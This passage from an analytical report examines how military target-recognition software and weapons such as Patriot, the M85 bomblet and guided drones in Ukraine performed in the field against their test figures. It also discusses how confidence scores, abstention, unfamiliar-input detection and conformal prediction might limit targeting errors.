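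Training at more angles did not help in Shaya's experiment. A network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71% on images at 45 degrees, while one whose training images were split between 15 and 30 degrees scored 64%. The total number of training images was fixed, so adding an angle left fewer images at the others. A developer who can collect more images may get a better result.

More worryingly, filling in only part of the image library made recognition worse for the vehicle types left out. When the nearest training images were 45 degrees from the test angle, the network recognised 22% of vehicles. When Shaya added images at the test angle for most vehicle types, accuracy on the remaining types fell to 9%, because the network mostly labelled them as types it had seen at that angle. Armies' libraries are likely to have similar gaps, with many pictures of common vehicles and few of rare ones.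 If a library covers enemy tanks at the weapon's angle but not a local make of bus, adding more tank pictures could make the software more likely to call the bus a tank. Shaya tested civilian vehicles, so the results can't show how often this would happen.

### The missile detector that scored about 25%

American Major General Daniel Simpson gave a much-cited example of this kind of failure in 2021. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (listed in a December news roundup by Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2021) reports his account of an experimental program for recognising missiles. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an angle. When it then received data from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, Simpson said it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent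 of the time".

The 90% in the headline was the program's confidence in its answers, most of which were wrong, and not an earlier test result. The program had performed well under the original conditions, but Defense One gives no figure for its accuracy there, so the size of the drop is unknown.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed, although Defense One calls this a "subtle tweak". Its account doesn't show how much each change reduced accuracy. Shaya's networks were also right about a quarter of the time after a 45-degree change of angle, but this may be a coincidence because the tasks are so different. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on target recognition.

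### Project Maven in the snow

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video for objects using software. Maven supplies information to people and is not itself an autonomous weapon. York (2024), in *NYT*, attributes the best-known accuracy figures to Bloomberg: soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's software does so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow.

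These figures are weaker evidence than the radar experiments. York does not report how many images the testers used or how often the software mistook something else for a tank. If 60% and 30% are detection probabilities, as the wording suggests, the snow raised the share of tanks the software missed or mislabelled from 40% to 70%, but its effect on how often the software mistook civilian vehicles for tanks is unknown. The soldiers' 84% may also come from easier images than the software's 30%. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported another test in which the software alone had a "precision" of 44% and people alone about 85%, so the software's score evidently depends a good deal on the test.

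The software started poorly in Ukraine because it had not been adapted to the country, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022, according to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). Engineers gathered more satellite images and retrained it, partly on the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and it began to find targets. It is unclear how much of the lost accuracy they recovered.

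According to the review *Point, click, destroy*, Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book about Maven describes models that had a 70% success rate in Afghanistan and 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. This drop is consistent with the models relying on the background, but clothing, light and cameras may have changed too. The review adds that the software struggled to recognise tanks in Ukraine with their turrets blown off, and that training a single algorithm takes perhaps 10,000 accurately labelled images.

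Maven has since grown into a larger system. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that every US combatant command uses the Maven Smart System, and she told Bateman that it draws on about 179 data feeds. An old score for finding tanks in images therefore does not measure how well the present system performs. Wider use also does not show that Maven has become more accurate. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that there is no evidence Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm.

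Moving the recognition software onto drones has been harder. Engineers adapted Maven's algorithms to recognise Chinese warships, using a large amount of data from the region, and the software sometimes recognised a destroyer. But Manson says automatic target recognition has not succeeded on these drones, partly because it is difficult to install on many different aircraft.

### Can testers foresee the failures?

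*Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (Holland Michel, 2021), argues that some failures of autonomous systems are certain to happen but impossible to anticipate. In this account, a system performs as intended only if the data it collects are complete, accurate, relevant and similar to the data its developers used. War is harsh and changeable, and the enemy interferes on purpose, so the battlefield will always contain more variety than any test set. The system will therefore eventually receive data unlike anything its developers tried, and they cannot know in advance how it will respond.

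Recognition errors are more dangerous when testing did not reveal them. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* compares two examples. Soldiers can watch for a camera confusing trees with civilians if testing has shown that it does so. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for people, and this never happened in testing, soldiers have no reason to doubt the system until after the shooting.

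A test engineer could reply that most shifts can be listed, tested and bounded. MSTAR's extended conditions are such a list, and CHANCE's *Informing the Warfighter* recommends designed experiments for defence testing, which are one way to test the conditions on a list like this. The well-known failures support this reply better than they support UNIDIR's position. Snow in Ukraine in February was predictable, as were damaged tanks in a war. The people who connected a new sensor to the missile detector knew the sensor had changed. Researchers had been warning about MSTAR's backgrounds for more than two decades before Shaya's experiment. In each case, the developers or users had not tested a change that somebody could have identified in advance.

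Knowing what will change is not enough to predict how much performance will fall. Nobody could have predicted from the word "jungle" that a success rate would fall from 70% to 30%. A 13-degree change barely affects performance on MSTAR, while a 15-degree change ruins it on ATRNet-STAR. Changes also combine. CHANCE notes that older test strategies were typically inadequate for estimating how several factors interact, and that operational testers cannot control the weather or how users behave. Whether the damage can be predicted depends on the kind of change.

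| Change | Can testers measure its effect beforehand? |
|---|---|
| Sensor and viewing angle | Yes, because users know both and can stay within the tested range |
| Weather and season | Largely, if testers wait for the right days, but rare combinations will remain untested |
| Background | Partly, by testing in many held-out places |
| Degraded data | Partly, because simulated faults may differ from real ones |
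| Damaged or modified vehicles | Only for examples they have, and a war keeps producing new ones |
| New bystanders | They can estimate how common these will be, but not how the software will label them |
| Deception | Only for methods they already know |

*ATRNet-STAR* reports that researchers often simulate a partly hidden vehicle by setting part of the image to zero, but that such a vehicle looks different in real radar images. A program could therefore pass a simulated test and still fail to recognize a vehicle behind a real tree.

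The estimate for new bystanders comes from a standard statistical method named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose a surveillance drone records 1,000 vehicles in a district, and 30 of them belong to types that appear only once. The method estimates that about 3% of the vehicles the drone meets next will be of types it has not recorded. An engineer can therefore estimate how common UNIDIR's unknowns are without being able to describe them. If a cautious planner assumes that the weapon would attack every vehicle of an unrecorded type, those vehicles alone add about three percentage points to the false-positive rate, which is far above the rate of about 1 in 4,000 that the classifier on the public road needed.

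The method works only if the next vehicles come from the same population as the recorded ones, and an enemy has good reason to make them different. UNIDIR's argument is strongest on this point. Testers can measure performance against known deceptions, but the enemy chooses the next one after seeing how the weapon behaves.

The weapon's own success can also change the mix of targets. Suppose an enemy has 100 tanks, of which 80 are easy to recognise and 20 are hard, perhaps because of extra armour. The software detects 95% of the easy tanks and 20% of the hard ones, so its overall detection probability is 80%. If the weapons destroy every tank the software detects, 4 easy tanks and 16 hard ones remain. The detection probability for those is 35%, even though neither the software nor the enemy's methods have changed.

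## How have fielded weapons performed against their test figures?

A classifier's test covers only one part of a weapon. Batteries, radios, fuzes, crews and the enemy also affect what happens after launch, and the field is the first place they all act at once. Comparing a whole weapon's test record with its field record requires a test figure, a count of what the weapon did in the field, and one definition of success for both. Armed forces seldom publish all three. The fullest records cover the American Patriot missile in two wars and an Israeli artillery bomblet, the M85. Recent claims about drones have less evidence behind them.

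### Patriot in 1991

Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system that uses radar to track incoming objects and a computer to guide interceptor missiles towards them. The US Army built it to shoot down aircraft and later adapted it to intercept short-range ballistic missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired about 80 modified Scud missiles that came down in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) estimates that Patriot engaged about 44 of them. The Pentagon counted the launch of one or more interceptors at a Scud as one engagement, whatever the result.

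*Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992) reports that the Army called its engineering tests of this version of Patriot completely successful. But Iraq had lengthened its Scuds and lightened their warheads to make them fly farther. The modified missiles arrived at about 2,000 to 2,200 metres per second, compared with 1,600 to 1,800 for the Soviet missiles Patriot was designed to stop, and they tended to break up on the way down, so the warhead fell among debris. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Patriot could not engage these missiles. The Army and its contractor changed the software in less than a week.

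During the Gulf War, officials claimed a near-perfect record for Patriot. General Norman Schwarzkopf spoke of 33 successes out of 33 and President Bush of 41 out of 42, according to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* The Army then lowered its figure several times. In April 1992 it told Congress that it was highly confident of a kill for only a quarter of the warheads Patriot had targeted, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*. *Operation Desert Storm*, a September 1992 report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found strong evidence for far fewer. The last column below applies each percentage to 44 engagements.

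| Source of the figure | Successful engagements | Number, if there were 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Army, March 1991 | 96% | 42 |
| Army, May 1991 | 69% | 30 |
| Army, April 1992 | 59% | 26 |
| Army, April 1992, high confidence only | 25% | 11 |
| GAO, September 1992, strong evidence only | 9% | 4 |

The Army counted an engagement as a success if Patriot destroyed or disabled the warhead, or diverted it from the defended area. Crews could not reliably observe any of these outcomes. Their computer displayed a "probable kill" when the interceptor exploded near the Scud's calculated position, but the fuze could detonate the interceptor at up to six times the distance at which it was likely to damage the Scud. On Patriot's first day of use in Israel, the batteries reported hits on missiles that flew on and exploded on the ground. No one could check most engagements against radar data afterwards because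 crews did not routinely run recording devices, apparently out of concern that these might make the system malfunction.

The Army therefore relied heavily on what people found on the ground. Davis (1992) described this evidence to Congress for GAO in *Operation Desert Storm*. One engineer spent 24 days visiting impact sites in Saudi Arabia, but he reached them days or weeks after the impacts, when the craters had often been filled and the wreckage removed. His draft report covered about a third of the Saudi engagements. It assumed that Patriot had destroyed a warhead unless someone had found damage, although some units had not looked for any. The Army's other main source was a spreadsheet that an officer had compiled from telephone calls to keep himself informed. In several of the supporting records, crews claimed to have destroyed more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched.

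Some Scuds broke up and landed as duds even though nobody had fired at them, so a dud warhead was weak evidence that Patriot had hit it. Even careful searches would have needed to compare the Scuds that were fired at with those that weren't.

GAO found strong evidence that Patriot destroyed the Scud's warhead in 9% of engagements, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it. It found weaker evidence for another 16%. These add up to 25%, the share in which the Army had high confidence, so GAO and the Army were probably using the same total number of engagements. One sentence in the summary of GAO's report gives the 9% as a share of "launches", which would be a different result. The Army fired 158 interceptors, so four destroyed warheads would be 2.5% of launches.

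The success rate also left out launches at false targets. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, Patriot batteries fired at least 45% of the 158 interceptors at debris or objects that did not exist. Hildreth lists automatic launches against false targets among the questions the Army had not tried to answer. A commander deciding whether to let a weapon fire by itself would want to know how often it fires at false targets at least as much as its success rate.

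Patriot may have destroyed some warheads without leaving strong evidence, so nine per cent is not an estimate of how well it worked. Critics looked for evidence of misses instead. Theodore Postol of MIT, who studied television footage with a colleague, told Congress that in about 25 attempts all but two to four interceptors had missed by hundreds of metres or more. The physicist Peter Zimmerman objected that a Scud travels about 35 metres between two video frames, so a hit can look like a late explosion behind the target. That explains an apparent miss of tens of metres but not one of hundreds. Lewis and Postol (1993) acknowledged other limits, including missing information about camera positions. Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman, two of whom worked for Patriot's maker, Raytheon, replied that the critics' criteria all but guaranteed a finding of failure.

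Sullivan and colleagues, a panel of physicists, judged most of the technical objections to the video study weak and said the Army should have used the footage, but they did not estimate Patriot's success themselves. Moshe Arens, Israel's defence minister during the war, later said Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. Patriot's defenders pointed out that so many Scuds should have caused far more destruction if nothing had stopped them. The early claims were certainly wrong, and the number of warheads destroyed is probably closer to GAO's four than to the Army's 26, but nobody can now establish it.

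A Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept a Scud because a software error made its tracking less accurate the longer it ran. It had been running for over 100 hours and looked for the missile in the wrong place, according to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). Short tests would have missed this error, however many were run, and would still have produced a good score.

### Patriot in 2003

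In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot performed better against missiles than its latest tests had suggested. The Army's new interceptor, the PAC-3, destroys a missile by colliding with it. Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) reports that it hit 10 of 11 targets in developmental tests but fewer than half in operational tests, mainly because of computer faults. The article attributes the figures to an unnamed Pentagon official. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because 10 hits in 11 are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 36% at 95% confidence, and the interceptor missed more than half its targets in the operational tests.

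During the war, nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas Patriot was defending, and Patriot engaged all of them. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted eight successes and one probable success. This time other sensors observed enough of the engagements to support the count, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

The record of nine kills doesn't prove that the operational tests were too pessimistic. According to the Arms Control Association, the new interceptor made only two of the kills, and older missiles made the rest. An interceptor that succeeds half the time would succeed twice in a row one time in four. For the system as a whole, nine successes without a failure still leave a failure rate of up to 28% possible. The Iraqi missiles were also relatively slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds had, although the board thought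 other features of the task made it somewhat demanding.

In the same weeks, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. They hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March and an American F/A-18C returning to its carrier on 2 April. The system had classified one aircraft as a missile homing in on its radar and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery, apparently because the battery was mistaken for an enemy one.

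The Defense Science Board named three shortfalls. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very badly, as it had in many training exercises. Patriot batteries received little information from other radars and headquarters. Patriot's mostly automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks and was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties while Iraq fired nine missiles, a ratio the board rounds to 4,000 friendly objects for each enemy one. Training may also have contributed. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had become less skilled at tracking aircraft.

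The Patriot figures show how prevalence affects precision in a real war. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. Its radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so the error rate per observation was perhaps one in a million. Yet if Patriot attacked only 11 objects in total, its precision was 82%, because two of them were friendly. A test with a few dozen aircraft would almost certainly have found no errors of this kind. Testers would have needed about 60,000 error-free sorties, more than the coalition flew in the war, to be 95% confident that the error rate per sortie was at most one in 20,000.

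The totals are firm, but the causes are less certain. The board says the data were often insufficient to establish exactly what failed, and it published only a summary of its classified report. A British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, summarised by The Register (2004), also blamed a system error linked to the aircraft's failed identification equipment. It added that the Patriot crew were inexperienced and relied heavily on the technology.

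### The M85: 1% in tests, 10% in Lebanon

The M85 is a bomblet of about 300 grams, designed to explode when it hits the ground. An artillery shell scatters 49 of them over an area. Although the M85 is not an autonomous weapon, it is useful here because bomblets that fail to explode, called duds, stay on the ground, where people can count them. Investigators have no comparable physical evidence of how often a drone's software has misidentified a vehicle.

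The M85 bomblet has a backup fuze that should destroy it if the main fuze fails. Its makers presented test results showing failure rates as low as 1%, which persuaded many countries to buy it, according to Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance charity. When the British Army used it in Iraq in 2003, commanders assumed a failure rate of 0.74%. Norway ran a larger test in 2006 and found 104 duds among 9,408 bomblets, or 1.11%.

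Israel fired M85s into southern Lebanon in the same year, and King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, counted the duds. Israel had not said how many shells it fired, so they worked from the traces each strike had left. They studied six sites in detail, and three had good enough evidence for firm failure rates of 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%. These rates exclude duds from shells that opened too low or not at all, including 43 at one site, because such duds are poor evidence of the bomblet's own reliability, so the failure rate that residents faced was higher.

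The difference arose because the Norwegian test measured conditions unlike those in the field, not because its sample was too small. If all 9,408 bomblets failed independently, the upper bound on the failure rate was about 1.3% at 95% confidence. The bomblets came from 192 shells, and those from one shell may fail together, but even counting each shell as a single trial would raise the bound to only about 3%.

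King and colleagues identify several of them. In Norway the bomblets fell on flat, hard gravel, which suits an impact fuze. Because the main fuze nearly always worked, only 35 bomblets depended on the backup, and it failed in nine of those. The backup was supposed to justify the low failure rate, but it contributed very little, since the rate would have been 1.38% without it rather than 1.11%. The gun also mattered, because a larger propellant charge makes the shell spin faster and puts more stress on the bomblets. With the largest charge in the Norwegian test the failure rate rose to 1.47%, and Israeli guns could use a larger charge than that.

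Conditions in Lebanon were otherwise favourable, with mostly hard ground, good weather and professional gunners under little stress. According to the study, results would probably be worse with old stocks, poorly trained crews or soft ground.

There are two reasons for caution about the 10%. First, clearance teams reported sites because they had found duds there, so the sample excluded strikes that left none. That could exaggerate the average, and clearers at another site made a rough first estimate of 1.5% to 3%, though they expected to find more. But selection is unlikely to fully explain the high figure, because if bomblets failed independently 1% of the time, only about one shell in 7,500 would leave five or more duds. Second, the study argued against exempting such bomblets from a treaty then under negotiation, so its authors were not neutral. However, one of them was chief scientist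 at the defence research establishment of Norway, whose government had bought the weapon and published the 1.11%.

The low test figure may have influenced how soldiers used the M85. The study reports Human Rights Watch's view that British forces took less care with the weapon because they had been promised few duds.

### Three hit rates from one campaign

A hit rate for drones can be calculated with several denominators, while a dud rate has an obvious one, the number of bomblets in the shell. In a hypothetical campaign, a brigade sends out 200 drones. Jamming, air defences and flat batteries stop 80, and the other 120 reach the target area. Of these, 60 find something and lock on to it, meaning the guidance software starts to follow it, and 48 hit what they locked on to.

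| Counted per | Calculation | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drone launched | 48 / 200 | 24% |
| Drone that reached the target area | 48 / 120 | 40% |
| Lock-on | 48 / 60 | 80% |

All three rates are correct. The guidance engineer wants the rate per lock-on because it isolates the part the engineer can improve, but the commander needs the rate per launch. A commander who needed ten hits and planned on an 80% hit rate would send 13 drones and could expect about three hits. Getting ten would take around 42 drones.

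Comparisons between weapons are even easier to get wrong. If the brigade's old drones hit on 20% of launches and the maker of the new ones advertises hits on 80% of lock-ons, most of the apparent fourfold improvement comes from counting lock-ons instead of launches. Per launch, the new drones raised the hit rate from 20% to 24%.

The numerator also varies, because a hit can mean striking the vehicle, disabling it or exploding nearby. Several drones may hit one tank that had already stopped working. All three rates include hits on whatever the drone locked on to, so hitting a bus would raise them as much as hitting a tank.

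### Self-guided drones in Ukraine

The most widely quoted figure for guided drones comes from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. The report's author, Kateryna Bondar, once advised the Ukrainian government (Breaking Defense, 2025).

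An ordinary attack drone depends on its radio link until impact, and jamming often cuts the link before then. Manufacturers now sell a small module, with a chip and sometimes a camera, that locks on to a target the operator has picked and completes the approach without a signal. In combat it does this from an average of about a kilometre away. So the improvement, if real, comes mostly from resisting jamming and needing less skill from the pilot. A person still chooses the targets in these strikes, so the improvement doesn't show that software chooses them well. CSIS says that true autonomy was not yet present on the Ukrainian battlefield.

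The evidence consists of dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. They know the subject, but the manufacturers sell the modules and the officials want to attract support for them. The headline finding gives percentages without the number of launches. The reported gain of three to four times fits a starting rate of 20%, but from 10% the gain would be seven or eight times.

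The report also says that guided drones can often achieve their objective with one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is consistent with its hit rates if they are per drone launched, since a rate of 10–20% would require five to ten drones per hit on average, and a rate of 70–80% fewer than two. The agreement is some evidence that the rates are per launch, though both claims may come from the same people.

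The definition of success is harder to check. According to the report, precision is not very high, and Ukrainian forces expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point. The choice of radius can greatly change the success rate. If a drone's misses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three metres in each direction, it lands within one metre of its aim point 5% of the time and within five metres 75% of the time. If the old 10–20% figure included only direct hits on vehicles, part of the rise came from a looser definition of success.

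The drones may also have had different missions. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones of all kinds. Units with so few of the AI-enhanced ones might save them for heavily jammed areas, which would make the comparison understate their advantage, or give them to the best crews, which would overstate it. A brigade could measure the advantage by choosing at random which kind of drone to send against each target and recording every launch. The direction of the claim is believable, since a drone that no longer needs its radio link in the last kilometre ought to hit more often, but the exact size of the gain is too uncertain to plan with until someone publishes such a record.

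### Heat, wind and batteries

Much can go wrong before a drone reaches a target, as a US Army exercise showed in July 2026. Project Convergence was ten days of simulated combat at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert, in temperatures near 43°C. The details come from a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Russian by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval. Servers overheated, and batteries ran down and would not recharge. Soldiers wrapped T-shirts soaked in iced water around antennas to keep them working. A sergeant testing an Anduril drone had to land it early because of the heat, and he said the company needed to address overheating. Operators also lost control of drones in strong wind, and the drones flew behind rocky peaks and out of contact.

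Soldiers adapted by flying drones only at certain times, and for no more than half their maximum endurance, to save batteries and avoid losing aircraft. Hit rates don't measure this caution, but it changes what a weapon can achieve. The hypothetical munition that searched 50 square kilometres of desert, with a false target attack rate of 0.01, succeeded in half its missions. If it could search only 25 square kilometres, it would succeed in 28% with the same sensor, software and warhead.

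The summary also reports that AI tools greatly sped up intelligence analysis and target selection. This speed does not show how many of the selected targets were correct, and the drones themselves were not fully autonomous.

An exercise is a test rather than combat, and one of its purposes is to find faults. The July heat at Fort Irwin was predictable, and the *Journal* pointed out that American forces have fought many campaigns in similar temperatures. A commander should therefore treat the maximum endurance on a manufacturer's data sheet as a test result, and ask at what temperature and in what wind it was measured.

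### Why nobody counts the wrong hits

Battle damage assessment, the last step of the kill chain, is the process of finding out what an attack did. It is the obvious source of data on how autonomous weapons behave in use, but a poor source of data on misidentified targets. Its usual purpose is to decide whether to attack again, so analysts check whether the intended target still works. If a weapon burns a tractor and logs it as a tank, the attack can be counted as a success.

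Results are often unreliable even on the simpler question of what a weapon destroyed. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) compared claims about the F-117 aircraft, Tomahawk missiles and laser-guided bombs with the available data, and found many of the claims overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify.

Witness accounts cannot replace recordings of an engagement. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Hildreth uses the case to show how badly participants can remember combat. Officers' accounts of whether the airliner had been climbing or descending contradicted their own ship's radar tapes, and without the tapes those accounts would have been the record. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, there is not even a witness of this kind, so the weapon's own data matter more.

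Investigations also depend on who was hit. After Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, the Army and the Air Force both investigated, US Central Command gave its view, and a Pentagon advisory board spent ten months on the system. Militaries track their own aircraft and notice when one is missing. They usually have no such record of a civilian van on an enemy-controlled road, and the attacking force may be unable to reach it. Counts of wrongful attacks are therefore likely to be most complete for friendly forces and least complete for enemy civilians.

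Suppose a second drone films 30 of the brigade's 48 hits clearly enough for analysts to identify the wreck, and they find 27 military vehicles and three civilian ones. The other 18 are unknown, so the share of hits that were wrong could be anywhere from 6%, if all 18 were military, to 44%, if none were. Reporting only the identified cases gives 10%, which is right if the filmed strikes resemble the others. They may not, because a drone sent to film a column of tanks will miss strikes on a side road. The draft report on Patriot's Saudi engagements counted a missile as destroyed wherever nobody had found damage. An army that counts its unidentified wrecks as military is likewise treating missing evidence as success.

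## Can confidence scores or human supervisors catch the errors?

Armies seldom learn afterwards which attacks hit the wrong object, so they have a strong reason to prevent such attacks. A weapon can hold fire when its confidence score is low, or a person can watch it and cancel attacks. Confidence scores tend to fail in the same conditions as the recognition software that produces them. A supervisor can do better, but only if they have information the software lacks and enough time to use it.

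### What a score of 95% should mean

Most classifiers give each object a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the classifier is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of research on object detectors, gives the example that detections with a score of 0.8 should be correct about 80% of the time. So if a calibrated classifier labels 1,000 objects as targets with a score of 0.95, about 950 of them should be targets, and chance would usually keep the count between 936 and 964. If testers find only 700 targets, the classifier is overconfident by 25 percentage points at that score.

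To get one figure for the whole range of scores, testers sort the objects into bins by score. In each bin they measure the gap between the average score and the share that were correct, and then they average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

calibration error = Σ (objects in bin / all objects) × |share correct − average score|.

If the same test included another 1,000 objects scored at 60%, and 600 of them were targets, the gap for that group would be zero and the calibration error would be 0.125.

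A low calibration error doesn't make the scores useful. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues point out in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) that a program can achieve a low error by giving every input the average rate as its score. On the public road where one vehicle in 200 is military, a program that gave every vehicle a 0.5% chance of being military would be perfectly calibrated but would never single out a tank.

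The figure also depends on what testers average over, as *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) shows for software that detects people in infrared images from drones. If one image contains a single detection with a gap of 5 points, and a crowded image contains nine detections with gaps of 45 points each, the average is 25 points per image but 41 points per detection. Reporting the average per image makes the errors in crowds look smaller.

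### Why calibration fails in the field

A change in prevalence is enough to make calibrated scores inaccurate. Suppose testers calibrated a classifier on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, so that a score of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 that a vehicle is military. On the public road, where 1 vehicle in 200 is military, the odds start at 1 to 199 instead of 1 to 1, and the same evidence raises them only to 19 to 199. Of 1,000 vehicles that score 95% there, about 87 would be military. Anyone who knows the prevalence can correct for this. A vehicle on the road would need a score of about 99.97% to have a 95% chance of being military.

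Changed conditions are harder to correct for because nobody knows beforehand how far the scores will be off. Lehmann and colleagues measured the effect on 16 image models that classified scenes in satellite and aerial pictures. On clean images, the models were right about 84% of the time, with an average calibration error between 0.03 and 0.04. The researchers then added simulated cloud at five levels. At the middle level, accuracy fell to 34%, and the calibration error exceeded 0.2 for 15 of the 16 models. At the highest level, accuracy was 15% and the errors ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Nearly all the models became overconfident, like the Air Force's missile-recognition program, which was 90% confident but right only about a quarter of the time.

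Motion blur did much less damage, so the amount of damage depends on the kind of change. A buyer could not have used the clean images to choose a model for cloudy ones, because the models' calibration ranking on clean images had almost no relation to their ranking at the middle level of cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07).

Recalibration did not solve the problem either. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's raw outputs by a single number, which developers choose so that the scores match the results on a set of labelled images. When those images were clean, the method did not help on cloudy ones. Among models pretrained on satellite and aerial imagery, the average error at the middle level of cloud went from 0.400 to 0.403. Averaging five classifiers helped somewhat. A third method roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images. The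 clouds were synthetic and the task was to classify scenes, so these numbers would not apply to a weapon, though its scores would probably fail in the same direction.

Some evidence suggests that better training helps. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports a method that cut calibration error by 40% on a collection of medical images, without using any images from the new conditions. The same cut would reduce an error of 0.40 to 0.24, which is still far too large for a commander to take the scores at face value.

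Recalibrating on the spot requires labelled examples from the new conditions, and *Generalization Under Scrutiny* describes recalibration without them as difficult. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) proposes checking an image classifier's calibration while it is in use by comparing its forecasts with what turned out to be true. An army could do this with a surveillance drone if analysts later identified the vehicles it had classified. When a munition destroys both its camera and its target, the army will rarely find out what the target was.

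Even successful recalibration corrects only the confidence score, not the detection itself. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment on foggy street scenes in which recalibration improved the scores, but the detector still located objects less well than in clear weather. An accurate score of 30% can stop a weapon from attacking a shape in the fog, but it doesn't help the weapon identify the shape.

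### Attacking only above a score

Abstention means that the weapon attacks only when its confidence score is high enough. This works the same way as the decision threshold, so a stricter setting makes the weapon miss more real targets. In the invented road example, the classifier had to miss nearly half of the military vehicles to reach 95% precision.

A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes when a system abstains on cases where its confidence is low. Testers rank the cases by confidence, drop the least confident ones step by step, and plot the error rate among the remaining cases against the share of cases attempted. The figures below are invented.

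| Share of cases attempted | Errors among them, in the test | Errors among them, in snow |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 40% |
| 80% | 5% | 39% |
| 50% | 1% | 38% |

In the test conditions, a commander who accepts that the weapon will pass up half its opportunities can expect one error in a hundred. In the snow column, the software's confidence scores are as high for its mistakes as for its correct answers, so holding fire loses opportunities and prevents hardly any errors.

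The satellite models behaved similarly. Dropping the least confident 10% of answers improved accuracy on clean images, but the gain disappeared as the images got worse, and for a few models dropping them slightly reduced accuracy. Lehmann and colleagues measured the area between each model's curve and the curve of an ideal ranking that drops every wrong answer first. The average area rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at the middle level of cloud. The researchers always dropped a fixed share of answers, whereas a weapon with a fixed confidence threshold would hold fire more often if its scores fell, which would help only if they fell far enough.

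Abstention also can't help with objects the detector missed, because they have no score. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* describes a detector trained on one collection of driving images and tested on another. At the chosen threshold, most of its errors were missed objects. A weapon with a rule to hold fire when people are near the target would still attack if its detector missed the people.

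### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Developers can also measure how closely an image resembles the training images, instead of using the confidence score. A neural network converts each image into a long list of numbers before it chooses a label. Software can calculate the distance between that list and the lists for the training images, and make the weapon hold fire if the distance is too large. Lehmann and colleagues think this kind of signal is more promising than confidence, but they leave open whether it would lead to better-calibrated predictions.

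With this method, developers can tell a commander how often the weapon will hold fire unnecessarily. If they set the limit so that 95% of familiar images pass, the weapon will reject about 5% of familiar targets. They can't say how often unfamiliar objects will pass, because they can test only the ones they have.

Suppose that 3% of the vehicles in a district are of types nobody has recorded, and that the detector stops the weapon from attacking 80% of them. If the weapon attacks the remaining 20%, they add 0.6 percentage points to its false-positive rate. That is 24 times the total rate of 1 in 4,000 allowed on the public road.

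The detector also depends on the network's internal numbers changing when the image does. In the satellite experiment, the models pretrained on satellite and aerial imagery showed smaller changes than the others when images were corrupted, but their accuracy also collapsed. A distance check on such a model might therefore miss the corruption. A good decoy is designed to resemble a real target, so the detector may classify it as familiar.

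### A guarantee from ranking

Conformal prediction provides a stronger guarantee, which holds even if the classifier's scores are badly calibrated. In its simplest form, testers show the classifier 3,999 civilian vehicles and record the highest "military" score. The weapon then attacks only objects that score above this threshold. If the next civilian vehicle comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 4,000, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is 1 in 4,000.

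The general method gives each object a set of possible labels. Developers record the score the classifier gave to the true label of each object in a calibration sample, then choose a cut-off that 95% of those scores meet. A new object's set contains every label whose score meets the cut-off, and it will include the true label at least 95% of the time. A weapon could attack when the set contains only "tank" and hold fire when it contains "tank" and "tractor".

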